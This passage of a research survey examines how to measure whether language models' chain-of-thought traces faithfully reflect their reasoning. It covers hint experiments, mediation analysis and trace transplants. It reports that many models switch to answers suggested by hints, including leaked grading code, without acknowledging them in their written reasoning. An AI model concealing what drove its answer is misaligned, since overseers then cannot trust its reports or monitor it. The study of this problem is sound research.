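Zaman and Srivastava applied this to the four tests from Lanham and colleagues and to two other measures. One checks whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, and the other compares the input words that influence the explanation with those that influence the answer. The test cases involved fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions.

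Replacing the explanation with filler dots was the most reliable measure overall, but the best measure varied by task and model. Measures that record a change in probability did better than those that record only whether the answer changed. This makes sense because both explanations in a pair often leave the answer unchanged, in which case the second kind of measure gives them the same score.

The ranking is not very stable. In the first version of the paper, paraphrasing ranked as the most reliable, although it did significantly better than chance in only five of eight comparisons. The filler test scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with another, and adding mistakes scored between 0.41 and 0.60 throughout. According to the published version, the results depend considerably on whether a rise in the answer's probability after the edit counts for or against faithfulness.

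Researchers also disagree about what a paraphrase should do. Zaman and Srivastava treat a stable answer after paraphrasing as a sign of faithfulness, because they assume the meaning hasn't changed. Resck and colleagues treat paraphrasing as damage and take a falling probability as a sign of reliance, so the same result would raise one score and lower the other.

The correct effect is known only if the knowledge edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava mainly edited knowledge by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote most of the explanations themselves so that each would mention the edited fact. They tested the edits by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. In the first version, it did so for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. A low score on analogies could therefore reflect a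 failed edit rather than a faulty measure.

A successful edit determines which explanation agrees with the model's beliefs, but not whether the model uses its trace. A model might still rely on an explanation that contradicts its beliefs, just as it can follow a false number in its working, and a test that detects this reliance would score lower for it. A poor diagnosticity score is therefore a reason not to treat a test as a measure of accurate explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the test fails to detect use.

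The swap puzzle would be a better example of a case where the model is known to use its trace. Qwen3-14B can't solve the longer problems without written steps, and when an arrangement is altered, it nearly always gives the predicted answer. If a confidence curve, a probe or a test with filler dots suggested that the trace didn't matter there, the measure would be wrong. Researchers would also need a model that writes sensible steps but demonstrably takes its answer from elsewhere, to find out how often a measure indicates use where there is none.

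## Separating a hint's effect through the trace from its effect around it

Hint experiments seem to show a model writing sensible steps but taking its answer from elsewhere. The experimenter adds a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did with the Stanford professor's opinion. If the model switches to the suggested option, the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the professor. The AI company Anthropic compares this to giving a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it.

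Current models still follow such hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from Redwood Research, tested thirty models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. Every model sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. All thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. When judging the same traces, Claude 3 Opus found considerably less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8.

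### What silence about the hint can mean

A trace that leaves out the hint may or may not have affected the model's answer. The model might settle on B as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, then write arguments for B that don't affect its answer. Or the hint might make the model more likely to write down facts that favour B, and the model might then base its answer on them. Both processes could produce the same trace.

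An example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) looks like the second case. The question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete, or closed. With a hint in the metadata, it writes that the path must be unobstructed and concludes that it must be open. The word "unobstructed" seems to lead to the wrong answer, but the model could also have written it to justify an answer it had already reached.

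Whether a single trace mentions the hint also depends partly on chance. Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of 16 traces acknowledges the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, it was close to 0.9. They see this as a sign that traces that don't mention the hint are often incomplete rather than misleading. But if a model acknowledged the hint at random in only 13% of runs, the probability that it would do so at least once in 16 runs would also be $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$.

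### Total, direct and indirect effects

To measure the two paths separately, researchers use definitions from epidemiology. Let $x=1$ if the prompt contains the hint and $x=0$ if it doesn't. $R(x)$ is the trace that the model writes after that prompt, and $Y(x,r)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and trace $r$. Pearl (2001), building on earlier work by Robins and Greenland, defined three effects, which for a hint are

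$$\text{total effect}=E[Y(1,R(1))]-E[Y(0,R(0))],$$

$$\text{natural direct effect}=E[Y(1,R(0))]-E[Y(0,R(0))],$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect}=E[Y(0,R(1))]-E[Y(0,R(0))].$$

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the trace the model would have written without it. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the hint out but substituting the trace the model would have written with it. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl called these effects "natural" because the intermediate variable can still vary naturally, whereas other definitions hold it at one fixed value.

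These invented probabilities of the hinted answer show how the effects are calculated:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect is $0.90-0.10=0.80$, the direct effect is $0.30-0.10=0.20$ and the indirect effect is $0.50-0.10=0.40$. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.60, because the hinted trace has a larger effect when the prompt also contains the hint. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the treatment present, which here gives $0.90-0.30=0.60$, so the two effects add up to the total. The share of the total effect that goes through the trace is therefore 50% or 75%, depending on the definition.

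### A combination that medicine cannot observe

In most fields, nobody can observe the mixed combinations in this table. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and may also protect the heart in other ways. Its natural direct effect depends on how a patient would fare if she took the drug but had the blood pressure she would have had without it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls such a combination a cross-world counterfactual. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that separating direct from indirect effects requires special assumptions even if each patient receives both treatments in random order. Naimi et al. (2014) review the long dispute over how to interpret these quantities and the independence assumptions behind them.

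With a language model, an experimenter can run the missing combinations of hint and trace. The model writes a trace from the prompt without the hint, the experimenter pastes that trace after the prompt with the hint, and the model's scores give the probability of each answer. The opposite swap works the same way. The independence assumptions also hold, because the software samples the trace and the answer separately.

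However, the model recomputes its activations at every token of the pasted trace with the hint in its context, so the hint can change those activations even though the words stay the same. That change is part of the hint's direct effect if "trace" means only the text, but not if "trace" also includes the activations.

### Traces that refer to a missing hint

Swapping traces can also pair a prompt with a trace that the model would almost never write for it. If the trace says "the professor suggests B" and the prompt mentions no professor, the model may treat the sentence as a mistake or simply copy the answer B. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how the trace affected the answer when the hint was in the prompt. Putting a trace written without the hint after a prompt that contains it is less of a problem, because models often write traces that don't mention a hint.

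In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) proposes measuring how implausible such combinations are. In one example, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. If an experimenter changes the earlier step and keeps the later one, the system would have produced that later step after the changed one only 10% of the time. Averaging this 10% with the 90% for cases where the earlier step stayed the same gives 50%. The average would be 50% whatever the rate of copying, so Mahale reports the two figures separately. For hinted traces, the corresponding figure would be the probability that the model produces them after the prompt without the hint.

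Experimenters can also leave out every trace that mentions the hint, which removes the worst mismatches but limits the estimates to traces that don't mention it. Hao and colleagues avoided the direct path by putting the suggestion only in the trace.

### Five models and three hints

Zaman and Srivastava estimated both effects for silent traces. Their three hints were the professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in four worked examples and the suggested option in the actual question. The table shows how often five models switched to the hinted answer on 500 OpenbookQA questions. The last column gives the share of professor-hint switches that a judge model classed as unacknowledged.

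| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares | Unacknowledged (professor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 98% | 5% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 7% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 74% | 9% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 98% | 1% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 17% | 31% | 13% | 65% |

The last column is unreliable. On 100 traces that people had also labelled, the judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements they found. It also ignored mentions that didn't credit the hint with influencing the answer. Zaman and Srivastava had to leave Qwen-3-32B out of the effect estimates for the professor hint on OpenbookQA because every one of its traces there contained words related to the hint.

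With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets (OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy). It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, but smaller for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveal the answer outright, so the trace only has to justify it, while the squares are subtle enough to influence the answer through the reasoning.

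Removing the trace gives a similar result. When the experimenters replaced Qwen-3-32B's silent traces on OpenbookQA with three dots, 47 of 65 answers changed with the black squares but only 36 of 146 with the metadata. But the hints also worked on different questions. The metadata switched nearly every answer in some models, while the squares switched few, probably on questions where the model was already unsure. If the effect estimates, like the removal test, cover only questions where the hint switched the answer, some of the contrast between hints may come from the questions.

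A larger problem may be that the published hinted traces all end by stating the chosen answer. If those statements were left in for the test, the indirect effect includes any tendency of the model to copy them, as in Garcia's experiments. The estimate of the direct effect would then be too low, because the hint would have to change the model's answer despite a trace that states a different one. Repeating the test without the final statements would show how much of the indirect effect comes from the reasoning.

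Zaman and Srivastava also conclude that traces can work by lowering the probability of the other options, because the indirect effect on those options was sometimes larger than the direct one. However, if the options were the only possible outputs, any rise for the hinted option would equal the total fall for the others, so the two measures can differ only because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. The result may partly reflect how likely the model was to answer with a letter.

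### Negative indirect effects in Qwen-3-32B

For Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on both datasets. With the hint removed from the prompt, the model was less likely to give the hinted answer after a trace it had written with the hint than after one it had written without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces in reasoning models may suppress the influence of implicit hints.

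These effects may be very small. The experimenters always chose a hinted option that the model had rejected after its own trace, so that option's starting probability was below one half and probably often close to zero. The indirect effect cannot push this probability below zero, so if the option started at 0.02, the trace could lower it by at most 0.02.

A negative value also doesn't mean that the trace worked against the hint when both were present. These invented probabilities would produce one:

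| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The natural indirect effect is −0.01, but the hinted trace raises the probability of the hinted answer by 0.60 when the prompt contains the hint. This could happen if the trace raised doubts about every option. Those doubts would make the model more willing to accept the hint when it is in the prompt, but without the hint the model would return to its first choice. Measuring the indirect effect with the hint present would distinguish this from a trace that actually suppresses the hinted answer.

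Percentages are misleading when the two paths oppose each other. If a hint adds 0.40 directly and subtracts 0.10 through the trace, the total effect is 0.30, and the direct effect is 133% of it. For this reason, Mahale warns against ranking causes by such shares.

### Transplanting a hinted trace piece by piece

Macar and colleagues used a similar swap to find out where in a trace a hint has its effect. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on each MMLU question 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut this trace after each sentence in turn, placed the text up to the cut after the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each cut.

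Let $b_i$ be the share of runs that end in the hinted answer after the first $i$ transplanted sentences. The effect of those sentences is $b_i-b_0$. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post about the experiment, illustrates this with a model that chooses the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% after eight sentences, an effect of 20 percentage points.

The rate usually rose gradually over the trace, with no sharp jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

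Small biases in a trace's remarks can add up to a large bias in the answer. A trace might contain 20 remarks, each favouring A or B, after which the model chooses B if more than half favour it. If each remark independently favours B with probability 0.5, the model chooses B 41% of the time. If a hint raises that probability to 0.6, the model chooses B 76% of the time, though no single remark would look suspicious.

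If the hint had acted only when the model gave its answer, the transplanted sentences would have had little effect until the trace stated its conclusion. The earlier rise is therefore good evidence that the model used the text. It is weaker evidence that the hint produced the text, because the experimenters picked traces that ended in the hinted answer. The rate would also climb towards 100% if the model had written a trace without a hint and happened to reach the same wrong answer. Transplanting such traces as a control would show how much of the pattern comes from this selection.

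The post reports some evidence that the hint shaped the text. The sentences that most increased the rate of the hinted answer tended to be the ones whose probability the hint had raised most. A classifier based on word counts also distinguished hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy.

In their hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues used regression to estimate that 77.5% of the effect of a candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender went through the kinds of sentences in the trace. However, a regression can attribute part of the effect to a sentence that states the decision without influencing it.

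### How many answers the hint must account for

Some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint. Of the questions that models first got wrong in the Redwood replication, they answered about 41% correctly at least once in five attempts without a hint. A switch to the right answer after a correct hint may therefore be due to chance.

Comparing rates over many runs sets a minimum on the hint's influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a measure that epidemiologists call the excess fraction. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of the target answer when the model writes a trace with the hint in the prompt, and $p_{01}$ is the same probability without the hint, the excess fraction is

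$$\frac{p_{11}-p_{01}}{p_{11}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs with the hint and in 10 of 100 without it. The excess fraction is $(0.40-0.10)/0.40=75\%$, so the hint must account for at least 30 of the 40 answers.

The true share may be higher than the excess fraction. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model makes the right diagnosis every time it sees a certain laboratory value and half the time when it doesn't. The excess fraction is 50%, but the model may have relied on the value in every run, even though its other evidence would have been enough in half of them.

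Bürger and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen3-8B's diagnoses of thyroid disease, deleting one item at a time from the patient's record. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a remark on whether thyroxine use was in question influenced at least 24%. These averages cover only patients for whom deleting the item lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points. The excess fraction includes influence by any route, so it can't show whether the item acted through the trace.

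### Adding the information once the answer has settled

To test whether the missing item can affect the answer without going through the trace, Bürger and colleagues added it late in the reasoning. They generated 1,000 traces per patient without the item and forced the model to answer at 20 evenly spaced points in each. They then found the earliest point $i^*$ after which the forced answer no longer changed. They added the item there because the model can't yet make the diagnosis at earlier points, and by the end the trace often already contains one.

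At $i^*$, they put the item into the prompt but kept the trace's text and activations, together written $h_0$, exactly as they were. The model therefore had only the computation at one final token in which to take the item into account. With $x=1$ if the prompt contains the item, the early-answer direct effect is

$$P(\text{target}\mid x=1,h_0,\text{stop at }i^*)-P(\text{target}\mid x=0,h_0,\text{stop at }i^*).$$

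The effect around the trace averaged about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine remark. When the experimenters kept only the trace's text and let the model recompute the activations, the figures were 8% and 22%. Some of the thyroxine remark's influence therefore went through the activations at the trace's tokens without changing any words.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that most of the influence can't bypass the reasoning. This is plausible, but the test probably understates the direct effect. In most individual traces, the forced answer's probability rose in one jump, so the model may already have been confident at $i^*$, leaving the new item little room to have an effect. The remaining 93% or 86% includes any interaction between the item and the trace, so it isn't the natural indirect effect. The estimates come from only 13 patients for sex and 14 for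 thyroxine.

### Why one response cannot be labelled

None of these measures can generally establish whether a hint influenced a particular response. If the answer changes when the same question is run without the hint, the change might be due to chance. Bürger and colleagues argue that reusing the same random numbers doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 to choose the first word of the trace. With the hint, it writes "Mercury" for any number below 0.6 and "Coins" otherwise. Without the hint, the boundary is 0.5. Draws of 0.45 and 0.55 both give "Mercury" with the hint, and the two runs could produce identical traces and answers. Without the hint, 0.45 still gives "Mercury" but 0.55 gives "Coins", which may lead to a different answer. The test would then label only the 0.55 run as influenced by the hint, although the model did the same computation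 in both runs with the hint.

An unchanged answer is no more conclusive. In Mahale's example, the result depends equally on an earlier step and on a later step that usually copies it. In about one run in ten, the random numbers make the later step do the opposite. In those runs, changing the earlier step also changes the later one, and their effects on the result cancel exactly, so the earlier step seems to have no effect.

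Placing a trace after the unhinted prompt can show whether its text is enough to produce the hinted answer, but not whether the model would have written that text without the hint. The exception is when the excess fraction is 100%, meaning that the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. In that case, the hint must have influenced every response that gives it.
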